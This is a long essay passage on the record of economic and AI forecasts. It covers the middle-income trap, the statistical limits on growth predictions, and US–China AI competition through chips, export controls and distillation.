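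Some evidence supports the trap. In a 2013 study, Shekhar Aiyar and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund predicted each country's growth from its starting income and other features, and counted large, lasting falls below the prediction. Middle-income countries had more than their share of these slowdowns, whichever cut-offs the researchers used to define middle income. But David Bulman, Maya Eden and Ha Nguyen, who measured income relative to the United States, found no unusual stagnation at any middle level. They found that the factors associated with growth differ between poor and rich countries, as Gill and Kharas had argued, but thought that countries could move smoothly from one set to the other.

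Middle-income countries can have sharp slowdowns more often than other countries and still move up as often. A country can only slow down sharply if it was growing fast beforehand, and many of the fast growers since 1950 were middle-income at the time.

In 2007 Gill and Kharas repeated an argument that middle-income countries had grown more slowly than both rich and poor ones. But in 2021 Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian reported that middle-income countries had grown faster than both since the mid-1980s. *At the Threshold*, a 2024 IMF paper by Imam and Temple, still argues that the trap is becoming more relevant. Ageing populations and new trade barriers could make it right about the future, even if the test results for the past hold.

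### Where the countries at risk are now

Gill and Kharas wrote about East Asia, including China, Malaysia and Thailand. By 2013, Turkish economists were publishing plans for Turkey to escape the trap. In 2016 Mateusz Morawiecki, then Poland's deputy prime minister, listed the middle-income trap first among five traps that his development plan was meant to avoid. Felipe and the World Bank both included Brazil and South Africa on their lists. The table compares these seven countries in 2007, when the original book was published, and in 2025. The high-income threshold rose from 11,455 dollars in 2007 to 14,375 in 2025.

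| Country | Income per person, 2025 (dollars) | Share of the threshold, 2007 | Share of the threshold, 2025 | Share of US income, 2007 | Share of US income, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 25,520 | 86% | 178% | 21% | 29% |
| Turkey | 16,300 | 70% | 113% | 17% | 18% |
| China | 14,230 | 21% | 99% | 5% | 16% |
| Malaysia | 12,380 | 57% | 86% | 14% | 14% |
| Brazil | 10,550 | 52% | 73% | 13% | 12% |
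| Thailand | 7,690 | 30% | 53% | 7% | 9% |
| South Africa | 6,270 | 50% | 44% | 13% | 7% |

The two definitions lead to quite different conclusions. Six of the seven countries have moved towards the threshold or past it, but only Poland and China have gained much on the United States. The difference is clearest in Malaysia, which rose from 57 to 86 percent of the threshold but has exactly the same income relative to the United States as in 2007. The figures use market exchange rates, and because the dollar was weak in 2007 and strong in the mid-2020s, every country's gain on the United States looks smaller than it would at purchasing-power parity.

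For Poland the forecast was wrong by either measure. Poland had been high-income since 2009, seven years before Morawiecki's plan, so he can only have been worried about the gap with Germany and other rich neighbours. The trap has described Brazil's relative position well, but it was of little use for South Africa, which has fallen back on both measures. Electricity shortages, a corrupt presidency in the 2010s and very high unemployment explain South Africa's decline better than competition from cheaper factories.

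Vice President Cevdet Yılmaz forecast in November 2025 that Turkey would join the high-income group based on that year's income, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enters high-income league for first time*. Turkey's income did pass the threshold, but the World Bank kept the country in the upper-middle group, along with Argentina, because the Atlas method works badly where inflation stays high. When prices rise by 30 percent a year and the currency falls by less, incomes look larger in dollars than they are.

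Malaysia and Thailand have disappointed people who expected them to follow South Korea, though neither has stopped growing. *Malaysia inches closer to high income status* (2026), a post on Maddruid's blog about Southeast Asian economies, calculates that Malaysia is now slightly above its previous peak of 85.8 percent of the high-income line, reached in 2019. At last year's pace it would cross the line in about six years, but Maddruid thinks that pace is unlikely to last and expects Malaysia to cross between the middle of the 2030s and 2040. Thailand is much further away. It would need another 21 years at 3 percent growth per person, and Ang cites a forecast of 1.7 percent growth for its whole economy in 2026.

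In its July 2026 update, the World Bank moved no country into the high-income group and none into a lower group. Viet Nam, with income per person of $4,970, and the Philippines, with $4,850, became upper-middle-income, as did Jordan, Micronesia and Sri Lanka. Viet Nam's exports grew by more than 15 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Its government aims to reach high-income status by 2045, which requires income per person to grow about 5.5 percent a year for twenty years. Viet Nam has recently grown faster than that, but Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia have grown more slowly for most of their time in the same income group.

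### China, 145 dollars short

China's income per person was 14,230 dollars in 2025, just below the high-income threshold of 14,375. Forecasts about China are easier to score than most because they are more precise. Vikram Nehru, a lead author of *China 2030*, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2012) that even with slower growth the country was likely to become high-income before 2030. His forecast looks good, with four years left. A prominent economist who advised the Chinese government expected it by 2022, according to the South China Morning Post's *China has yet to join the 'rich country' club* (2024), and was wrong. *China Surpassing the Middle Income Trap* (Zhou and Hu, 2021) sorted China's provinces by both fixed and relative income, but its title was premature, since the country was still below the threshold in 2025.

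The dates slipped partly because of the exchange rate. By the *South China Morning Post*'s figures, China was about 140 dollars short of the high-income threshold in 2021 and more than 1,000 short in 2023. Its economy grew in between, but the yuan lost value and the threshold rose with world inflation. In early 2026 *China Daily* estimated the 2025 figure at 14,503 dollars, which would have been enough, but it used the current exchange rate, while the World Bank uses a three-year average (The Daily Star, *China on track to reach high-income status in one to two years*, 2026).

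The arithmetic roughly supports that headline. Between 2024 and 2025, China's income in dollars rose by 4.2 percent and the high-income threshold rose by 3.2 percent. If both rates held, China's income would be 5 dollars below the threshold in 2026 and above it in 2027. A small change in the yuan's exchange rate could bring the crossing forward by a year or delay it.

If China crosses the World Bank's high-income line, the number of people living in high-income countries will roughly double, though China's average income would still be only about a sixth of America's. Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High Income Group*, a reprinted note from Our World in Data, reports that China spends a larger share of its output on research than many European countries do, but its output per hour worked remains far below that of rich countries. Gill and Kharas had expected firms in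 middle-income countries to struggle to innovate before wages rose too far. Their account doesn't allow for what happened in China, where firms learned to innovate while the country as a whole was still unproductive.

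## How far a country's growth can be predicted at all

The economists who argued over the middle-income trap had far better statistics than Rosenstein-Rodan had in 1961, and could compare more than a hundred countries. Better models forecast somewhat better, but unstable growth rates still limit their accuracy.

Easterly, Kremer and colleagues (1993), in *Good Policy or Good Luck?*, compared how fast output per worker grew in 100 countries in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. If the same countries had grown fast in every decade, the correlation between growth rates in one decade and the next would have been close to 1.

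| What they compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Growth per worker, 1960s with 1970s | 0.21 |
| Growth per worker, 1970s with 1980s | 0.31 |
| Growth per person in successive 30-year periods, 1870–1988 (23 countries) | 0.12 |
| Country characteristics such as schooling, one decade with the next | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Income per person, 1960 with 1988 | 0.92 |

Even the small correlations between growth in one period and the next depend heavily on a few countries. Without Botswana, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, the correlation between growth in 1960–73 and 1974–88 falls by half. Errors in the income data could also lower the correlation, because an income figure for 1970 that is too high makes growth look too fast in the 1960s and too slow in the 1970s. But the correlation did not rise when the periods compared were separated by a gap of a year or more.

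These results are as much a problem for structural forecasts in general as for the theory of a Confucian ethic, because features of a country that hardly change cannot by themselves explain growth that comes and goes.

Part of the instability came from shocks such as wars and jumps in world prices. In the 1980s, a country whose terms of trade improved by the equivalent of 1 percent of its output each year grew about 0.85 percentage points a year faster. Uganda's civil war lowered its growth by about 3 points a year in the 1970s. Prebisch was therefore right that export prices matter a great deal, but export prices were little use for forecasting because shocks helped different countries from one decade to the next.

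### The limit on forecasts from lasting features

Suppose a country's growth in any decade is the world average, plus the effect of its lasting features, plus luck that is independent from one decade to the next. If the variance (a measure of spread) between countries is 1 for the effect of lasting features and 2 for luck, the correlation of growth between decades is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or a third. Someone who knew the effect of every lasting feature perfectly could then explain a third of the variance in growth over one decade.

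Over thirty years good and bad luck partly cancel out, and the variance of average luck falls to 2 ÷ 3. The share that lasting features can explain rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3), or 60 percent. For a correlation r between decades and a forecast covering n decades, the formula is:

explainable share = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Length of forecast | If the correlation is 0.2 | If the correlation is 0.33 |
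|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20% | 33% |
| 15 years | 27% | 43% |
| 20 years | 33% | 50% |
| 30 years | 43% | 60% |

Rosenstein-Rodan forecast fifteen years ahead. If he had known every lasting feature of every country, he could have expected to explain about a quarter to two-fifths of the differences in their growth.

The limit depends on the assumption that luck in one decade is unrelated to luck in the next. If a burst of growth normally led to a pause, lasting features could matter more than the table implies, but Easterly and colleagues saw no clear reason to expect this over periods as long as a decade. The limit also applies only to forecasts based on features that stay the same, so someone who foresaw Taiwan's devaluation could have made a more accurate forecast than the limit allows.

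Another possibility is that lasting features determine how rich a country becomes relative to the leaders, and affect its growth only while it moves to that level. Suppose that technology in the richest countries improves by 2 percent a year, and that a poorer country closes 0.5 percent of its gap with them each year. It eventually settles at 0.5 ÷ (2 + 0.5), or 20 percent of their level. If a reform then lets it close 2 percent of the gap each year, it eventually settles at 50 percent. Its growth rises to 8 percent at first, then falls to 4.7 percent after ten years and 2.9 percent after thirty, even though the reform is still in place. On this theory, a forecaster needs to know what level a country is heading for and how far it still has to go, and cannot learn either from its recent growth rate.

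### The odds of a miracle

In 1995, Easterly asked whether a standard growth equation would have identified East Asia's successes. He used Barro's regression, fitted to 110 countries for 1960 to 1985, which estimates a country's growth from its income and school enrolment in 1960, the price of investment goods, government consumption, and the number of coups and assassinations. Actual growth typically differed from the estimate by about 1.4 percentage points.

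From these numbers he calculated each country's chance of a "miracle", meaning growth of more than 5 percent a year per person. South Korea's expected rate works out to about 3.1 percent, so a miracle required growing more than 1.9 points faster than predicted, which a country would have about a 9 percent chance of doing.

| Country | Chance of a miracle | Had one, 1960–85 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 60% | Yes |
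| Singapore | 35% | Yes |
| Malta | 31% | Yes |
| Cyprus | 30% | No |
| Greece | 27% | No |
| Guyana | 24% | No |
| Hong Kong | 23% | Yes |
| Jamaica | 19% | No |
| Taiwan | 17% | Yes |
| Gabon | 12% | Yes |
| South Korea | 9% | Yes |
| Chad | 0.001% | No |

The equation was somewhat helpful, since the only seven countries that had miracles were all among the 28 with the best odds. But South Korea ranked 28th, and Guyana ranked above Hong Kong. Guyana did become one of the fastest-growing economies in the 2020s, after companies began pumping oil off its coast, but that growth had nothing to do with its schools or politics in 1960.

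Easterly concluded that the four Asian economies had good policies and probably good luck, since any group of countries chosen afterward for its fast growth is bound to include some lucky ones. Takatoshi Ito, a Japanese economist who commented on the paper, disagreed. He argued that a large unexplained part is a sign that the equation is missing something, such as the way growth speeds up and slows down as a country catches up. He may be right, but the limit above suggests that adding more lasting features of countries to the equation would improve it only modestly.

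Even these odds are better than anyone could have calculated in 1960. The regression weighted each factor to best match growth between 1960 and 1985, which nobody knew beforehand. Some of the factors also come from within those years, such as South Korea's coups in 1961 and 1979, which a forecaster in 1960 would have had to foresee.

Bloom, Canning and colleagues (2007), in *Does Age Structure Forecast Economic Growth?*, ran a fairer test. They fitted equations to growth in 67 countries between 1960 and 1980, then used them to forecast growth from 1980 to 2000. An equation with 16 factors explained 66 percent of the differences between countries in the first period, and one with five factors explained 43 percent. But the larger equation forecast worse, with a typical error of 2.1 percentage points a year against 1.7 for the smaller one, because some of its extra factors had only matched chance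 variation in the first period.

All the forecasts were too high on average, because growth fell from 2.7 percent a year in the first period to 1.3 percent in the second, which the equations did not anticipate. The researchers then tried to predict only how each country would do relative to the average, and the typical error of the five-factor equation fell to 1.3 points. Assuming that every country would grow at the same rate would have given an error of 1.6 points, and assuming that each would repeat its own past growth would have done slightly worse. The equation therefore explained about a third of the differences between countries, which is at the low end of the limit for twenty-year forecasts.

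Some hindsight remained because Bloom and colleagues took their factors from a study of growth between 1960 and 1996. Their top-ranked factor was whether a country was in East Asia, which few people would have considered an advantage in 1960.

They also published forecasts for 2000 to 2020 so that others could check them. They expected China to grow fastest, at 5.9 percent a year per person, and by World Bank figures it grew by about 8. They expected 2.1 percent in India, which grew by more than 4. The forecast for Japan was 4.3 percent, raised by the bonus for being in East Asia, but Japan grew by about half a percent a year.

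### Regression to the mean in China and India

Twenty years after the 1993 study, many forecasters expected China and India to keep growing almost as fast as they had in the 2000s. Two of Easterly's coauthors on that study, the development economist Lant Pritchett and the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers, thought this very unlikely. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), they argued that unusually fast growth tends to slow toward the average.

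In their simplest equation, a country's growth per person in the 2000s was about 2.3 percent a year plus a fifth of its growth rate in the 1990s. A country growing by 10 percent a year would slow to about 4.3 percent in the next decade, and one growing by 1 percent would speed up to about 2.5 percent. Other versions allowed for poor countries growing faster. These forecasts put China's economy at about 20 trillion dollars in 2033, at 2013 prices and exchange rates, compared with 60 trillion if it kept up its old pace.

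They also counted 28 spells in which a country's income per person grew by more than 6 percent a year. The median spell lasted nine years, although their method could not record one shorter than eight, and median growth afterwards was 2.1 percent. China's spell had already lasted more than thirty years. They thought rapid growth was a bigger risk than the middle-income trap. A country with China's income but only average growth had about a 4.5 percent chance of a sharp slowdown. The chance was 5.7 percent if its income was at the most dangerous level instead, and 14.4 percent if it had China's income and was growing as fast as China.

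The table compares their forecasts with later growth, calculated from official statistics.

| Growth in income per person, percent a year | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, 2000–10 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Pritchett and Summers, 2013–23 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Pritchett and Summers, 2013–33 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Actual, 2013–23 | about 5.6 | about 5 |
| Actual, 2013–25 | about 5.5 | about 5 |

Their ten-year forecasts were too low for both countries, by less than a percentage point each, but they were much closer than assuming growth would continue at its old rate, especially for China. Some economists suspect that China's official figures overstate its recent growth, in which case the forecast for China was more accurate than it appears.

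The twenty-year forecasts look less likely to prove right. China would have to slow to about 1.5 percent a year from now on to average the forecast 3.9 percent from 2013 to 2033, and India would have to stop growing to match its forecast. Pritchett and Summers also argued that slowdowns tend to be sudden and large, and that China's authoritarian government made a sudden one more likely. China's slowdown has been gradual, apart from the pandemic years.

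East Asia Forum's *Asiaphoria or Asiaphobia* (2014), a reply to Pritchett and Summers, noted that neither China nor India had had a single year of falling output in a period when American output had fallen in five. India's output did fall in 2020, by about 6 percent, but recovered quickly. Extending Denmark's growth before the First World War to 2010 would have predicted its actual income to within 2 percent, but the reply called Denmark a poor guide to Asia because it was already rich in 1910. Pritchett and Summers had said much the same, explaining that the Danish forecast worked because Denmark had been growing at close to the world average all along.

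Regression to the mean works well for forecasting growth across a large group of countries but poorly for finding exceptions. Someone who applied it to South Korea in 1982, after twenty years of growth at 6.3 percent a year, would have forecast between 3 and 4 percent. South Korea grew by 8.4 percent a year until 1991.

### Why official forecasts are too high

Official forecasters rarely allow for much regression to the mean. In *Prognosis*, Ho and Mauro (2015) studied ten-year forecasts that IMF and World Bank staff made for about 70 developing economies between 2006 and 2013. For a country that had grown by 2.4 percent a year, the average of the group, the typical forecast for the next decade was 3.1 percent, while past patterns implied 2.0 percent. The gap was wider for countries that had recently grown fast.

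That comparison is with a statistical rule, not with actual growth. Shorter forecasts could be checked against actual growth, and IMF forecasts for 188 countries made between 1990 and 2007 were too high on average, with the overestimate increasing the further ahead the forecast. The IMF (2019) reported that ten-year forecasts of world growth had been too high in every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010. The global financial crisis explains part of this, but researchers had found the same optimism in earlier periods.

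Ho and Mauro suggest several reasons why growth forecasts tend to be too optimistic. An economist who expects a fast-growing country to slow down has to explain why, when its schools and institutions look the same as before. Few forecasters will predict another civil war for a country that has just had one, and many assume that governments will carry out the reforms they have promised. These errors can lead to much higher public debt. In Ho and Mauro's example, a government's debt is stable at 50 percent of output. If growth is 1 percentage point a year lower than expected and the government doesn't adjust, its debt passes 70 percent after ten years and 120 percent after twenty.

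*An Assessment of IMF Medium-Term Forecasts of GDP Growth* (de Resende, 2014) found that forecasts three to five years ahead met basic standards of efficiency for 70 to 80 percent of countries, and found no sign that the IMF's methods built in a bias. Pritchett and Summers had criticized the IMF's forecasts of growth per person for 2014 to 2018, which were 6.5 percent for China and 5.1 percent for India. China grew by about 6.4 percent a year and India by about 6. Recent growth is a better guide to the next five years than to the next twenty.

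Forecasts can be too high on average and still far too low for the countries that grow fastest. If an official expects 3 percent a year almost everywhere, most countries will grow more slowly and a few much faster, as with the forecasts in Rosenstein-Rodan's tables.

### Income levels last, and so did the gap until the 1990s

Relative incomes are much easier to predict than growth. The income rankings of 28 countries in 1870 and 1988 have a correlation of 0.82. A country that grows 2.5 points a year faster than the others for ten years becomes about 28 percent richer relative to them. It is still far poorer than countries that started with twenty times its income, and its lead in growth will probably shrink in the next decade.

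Someone with no theory could therefore have predicted in 1960 that the poor countries would still be relatively poor in 1988, and been right about most of them. An author who explained their poverty by raw materials, foreign capital or culture would have made the same prediction, so its success is weak evidence that the explanation was true.

The gap between rich and poor countries can narrow or widen even if their ranking stays the same. For most of the twentieth century poorer countries did not catch up as a group. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Subramanian and Sandefur, 2021) found that since the mid-1990s they had grown faster than rich ones on average, whatever their policies. Growth in developing countries had also become faster, steadier and more persistent than before. An *Economist* article on the website of the Center for Global Development puts the rate of catching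 up at 0.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2015, slow enough that half of the gap would take about a century to close. Poorer countries caught up in large part because fewer of them had economic disasters. According to the same article, income shrank on average in 42 percent of low-income countries in the 1980s and in only 16 percent in the 2000s and 2010s.

Michael Kremer, who co-wrote the 1993 study, reached a similar result with two colleagues in *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021). They used the 25 years since the first studies as a new test and found that poorer countries had been catching up since 2000, partly because the richest were growing more slowly, and that schooling, policies, institutions and even culture had become more alike across countries. Easterly reported in later work that economic policies had improved greatly around the world since the 1990s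 and that growth had tended to improve where they did, though he made no claim about cause. Country characteristics are therefore less fixed than they seemed in 1993, and a forecaster who treated them as permanent would have missed a change that affected most of the developing world.

Poorer countries may already have stopped catching up with richer ones. A column on Today in the Markets reports that a country's income had almost no relation to its growth between 2015 and 2022, and that poorer countries grew more slowly than richer ones between 2019 and 2022. The pandemic explains some of that, but the spread of incomes between countries had already stopped narrowing in the mid-2010s. Apricitas' *Low-Income Countries are Falling Behind*, from late 2024, found that the poorest countries had grown more slowly than the richest over the previous four years. Middle-income countries were still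 gaining, but at close to their slowest pace in two decades.

These studies count each country once, so Togo has the same weight as China. China and India, which together have more than a third of the world's people, were both still growing much faster than the United States.

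## Predictions about who will control advanced AI, and their record so far

Pritchett and Summers could check their growth forecasts for China and India after ten years. AI forecasts usually cover shorter periods, so several already have results. Most are structural, like the older forecasts about poor countries. Forecasters start from the money, chips and skilled people that a few companies and countries have, and conclude that nobody else will be able to compete.

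Control over AI can mean at least three things:

- building frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date
- owning the compute, meaning the processing power (mostly specialized chips in data centres) that developers need to train and run models
- setting the terms on which others use the models, such as who gets access and at what price

A country can have one of these without the others. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips, but no Taiwanese company builds frontier models. The Chinese company Moonshot builds models close to the frontier and lets anyone download some of them, which gives up most of its control over how people use them. The US government builds no leading model, but in 2026 it briefly put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Fortune (2026), the government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around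 Fable's safeguards.

The table applies the earlier questions about actors, outcome and date to five well-known forecasts.

| Forecast | Made in | Whom it covers | Predicted outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI superpowers | 2017–18 | All countries | The US and China take most of the gains, and China moves ahead | About 2028 |
| "Hopeless" to compete | June 2023 | Small teams, in India and elsewhere | They cannot match OpenAI in training large models | None |
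| Open models win | May 2023 | Google and OpenAI | Freely available models wipe out their lead | None |
| Chip restrictions work | 2022–24 | China | It stays years behind | None |
| A Chinese model comes first | October 2025 | Chinese developers | One tops a major ranking | October 2026 |

### Data, talent and the two superpowers

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who ran Google's business in China before becoming a venture capitalist in Beijing, argued in the newspaper essay *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that AI companies with an early lead tend to keep it. A company with more data makes a better product, which attracts more users, who supply more data. Success also attracts talented researchers, who improve the product further. He thought that the United States and China had already started this cycle, and that other countries faced "two insurmountable problems". Most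 of the profits would go to the two leaders, and growing populations would become a burden as software took over people's jobs.

The feedback loop between users and data keeps rivals out only if more data keep improving the product. If a system with 100 million users gains almost nothing from the data of the last 90 million, a rival with 10 million users can still match it.

Lee's 2018 book, *AI Superpowers*, predicted that China would overtake the United States in AI within a decade. As Chandler (2018) summarizes the argument in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, the age of discovery was over, so competent engineers with a lot of data could now beat brilliant researchers, and China had more than 800 million internet users who did much of their daily business by phone. In a talk about the book, Lee said China might pull ahead in as little as two years, according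 to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*.

The two-year version of the forecast was wrong. The ten-year version runs until 2028, and China has not yet overtaken the United States. Lee was right that two countries would build most of the leading models. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index counted 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China (Caixin Global, 2026). China also produced 41 percent of the top research papers, so AI talent was less concentrated in the United States than many people assumed. But private investment in American AI reached 285.9 billion dollars, and The Wire China's review of Lee's forecast found that most of the activity had taken place in the United States.

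Lee's reason for expecting China to win held up worse than his list of leaders. Chatbots such as ChatGPT learn mainly from text that any well-funded company can collect, so detailed records of Chinese phone payments gave little advantage. New research also turned out to matter a great deal. VentureBeat reports that Lee now expects China to dominate consumer applications and robotics, while the United States keeps its lead in research and in AI for businesses.

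In *The Great AI Duopoly*, an interview with Gardels, Lee also expected that within ten years a Chinese technology zone would cover Southeast Asia, Africa and part of South America, and an American one would cover North America, Australia and Europe. He thought Indian entrepreneurs would be open to partnerships with Chinese companies. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users in India, and OpenAI (2026) had chosen the Tata Group as its first Indian partner in a national programme. The zones overlap elsewhere too. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese models.

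### The cost of training

A frontier model costs a great deal to train and earns nothing until it is finished. A company that already sells a successful model can use the income and its investors' confidence to fund the next one, but a newcomer has neither.

The barrier is lower for a company that only wants to match an older model, because chips and training methods improve. Suppose the price of training a frontier model triples each year, while the price of matching any existing model falls by two-thirds. A model that costs 900 million dollars to train today would cost 100 million to match in two years, when a frontier model would cost 8.1 billion. A company with 100 million dollars could then match the two-year-old model, but not the frontier.

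Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, visited India in June 2023. Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who had run Google's business there, asked him how an Indian team might build a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. Altman, who was talking about the most advanced models, answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", as Zee News reported, and added that Indians should try anyway. C. P. Gurnani, who ran the Indian company Tech Mahindra, publicly accepted the challenge.

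Many people took Altman's remark as a verdict on India, but Storyboard18 describes it as a much narrower claim about small teams with limited budgets. Altman had a commercial interest in discouraging competitors, but that does not make him wrong. In February 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model, he returned to India and said that staying at the frontier was still expensive, but that small models that reason step by step were now "doable", though "not cheap".

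*Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) evaluates two models that the Indian start-up Sarvam trained from scratch in India, using compute from a government programme. The larger one scored 18 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, up from 8 for Sarvam's previous model, which was adapted from a French one. An open model of similar size that OpenAI had released eight months earlier scored 33. On some tasks that take several steps, Sarvam's larger model beat two foreign models with higher overall scores, but it solved only 1.5 percent of a hard set of programming problems, while one of those two solved 20.5 percent.

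Altman's remark has held up so far as a forecast about small Indian teams. If it meant that nobody outside a few American companies could compete in training foundation models, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot proved it wrong within two years.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long Chinese developers take to match each American score. In its data, which run to the end of 2025, every frontier model since 2023 is American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months.

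For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, seven and a half months after OpenAI's o4-mini scored 144.9. Each score is uncertain by about 3 points, roughly what the best American models gained between April and August 2025, so the lag of a single model could easily be several months longer or shorter.

Stanford's AI Index, by contrast, called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026), because DeepSeek had briefly matched the best American model in February 2025 and Anthropic's top model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. Stanford compared scores while Epoch compared dates, and a follower can be close to the leader in score but still months behind it.

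The choice of test matters just as much. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which took first place in the evaluator Arena's ranking of models by how well they build web pages. Arena calculates its ratings from people's choices between the work of two models. K3 had 1,679 points and Anthropic's Fable 5 had 1,631, according to The Decoder. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer K3's page about 57 percent of the time. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems written by expert mathematicians, K3 solved about 39 percent, while some American models solved close to 90 percent.

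Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026). In late 2026 American companies still make the strongest public models, though the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run, are Chinese. Comparisons of public models may understate the American lead, because Anthropic at first offered Mythos only to selected companies.

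### Chips and export controls

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. In October 2022 the US government restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It intended to leave Chinese developers with fewer and slower chips, so that they could train only smaller models or would take longer to train large ones.

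The computing power used for AI is already concentrated. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues catalogued about 500 AI supercomputers and estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance and China about 15 percent. Companies owned 80 percent, up from 40 percent in 2019, and governments and universities had most of the rest. These shares are rough because the catalogue covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own much of the American capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic rent a large part of the computing power they use.

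A simple calculation gives an idea of how many months of delay a shortage of compute might cause. Suppose that both sides use equally good methods, and that the effective compute behind the best models grows tenfold each year, counting better methods as if they were extra chips. Then:

lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(10)

| Leader's compute compared with the follower's | Lag |
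|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 6 months |
| 5 times | 8 months |
| 10 times | 12 months |
| 30 times | 18 months |
| 1,000 times | 36 months |

If compute grows tenfold a year, which is only an assumption, the catalogue's five-to-one compute ratio implies that China lags by eight months, close to the seven that Epoch measured. At that rate, the controls would have had to leave Chinese developers with a thousandth of the Americans' compute to hold China three years behind.

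Methods can matter more than this calculation implies. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with about 4 trillion trillion arithmetic operations. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a month later, took about 350 trillion trillion. R1 scored 139.3 on the index and Grok 3 scored 138.7.

Supporters of the controls seldom put a number on the American lead. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in September 2022 that America needed "as large of a lead as possible", which was a goal, not a forecast. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had chaired a US government commission on AI, put the lead at two to three years in May 2024. That November he said that China had caught up remarkably fast and that he had expected the chip restrictions to hold it back.

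By 2026 most estimates of America's AI lead over China had shrunk to months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of 6–12 months. According to Fortune, analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, but K3 came out in July 2026. K3's mathematics score indicates that it did not match Fable in every respect, so these analysts may have been less wrong than the headlines suggested. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought K3's release had cut the lead from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

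The forecast that China would stay years behind was wrong, since even the largest gap Epoch recorded was 14 months. The controls may still have had an effect, because Chinese developers might have caught up completely if they had had unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, but this can't be tested. Chinese developers also found ways around the controls. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, names three: smuggling Nvidia chips into China, renting them in data centres just outside the country, and training on the output of American models.

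In November 2026 Washington and the American companies moved against all three. The Commerce Department issued a new chip rule, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes American developers clamping down on Chinese use of their models. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent announced a delay to its next model and that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly before recovering in 2028. Parekh now puts the American lead at nine months, which is the upper limit given in Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). Nine months would be only slightly more than the average since 2023.

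### How much does distillation explain?

In distillation, a developer uses the output of a strong "teacher" model to train a weaker "student". In a November 2024 example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and compiled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's models. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes the project, drawing on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents.

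A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of compute because they can pay once for an American model to solve a difficult problem, then reuse the answer repeatedly in training. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

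A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed in on American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also cites analysts who think distillation is not the only explanation and point to Chinese efficiency. All three Reuters sources spoke anonymously, and both sides have reason to prefer their own accounts. An American official can use the charge of copying to justify tighter rules, while people close to Chinese companies would rather credit the companies' engineers.

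Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it requires access to that model, so a company that only distilled would always lag behind the developer it copied. K3's first place in web design suggests that Moonshot did more than copy, at least for that skill. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

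If distillation is the main cause, the gap should widen sharply once American companies block it. The November measures might have tested this, but the new chip rule came in the same month, so a wider gap in 2027 would fit either explanation. An unchanged gap would be more informative because it would count against both.

### Would open models erase the lead?

In May 2023 a memo by a Google engineer, Luke Sernau, leaked under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". Sernau argued that once a capable model's parameters were public, thousands of outsiders could improve it cheaply, and that they were already solving problems the large companies were struggling with. He predicted that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

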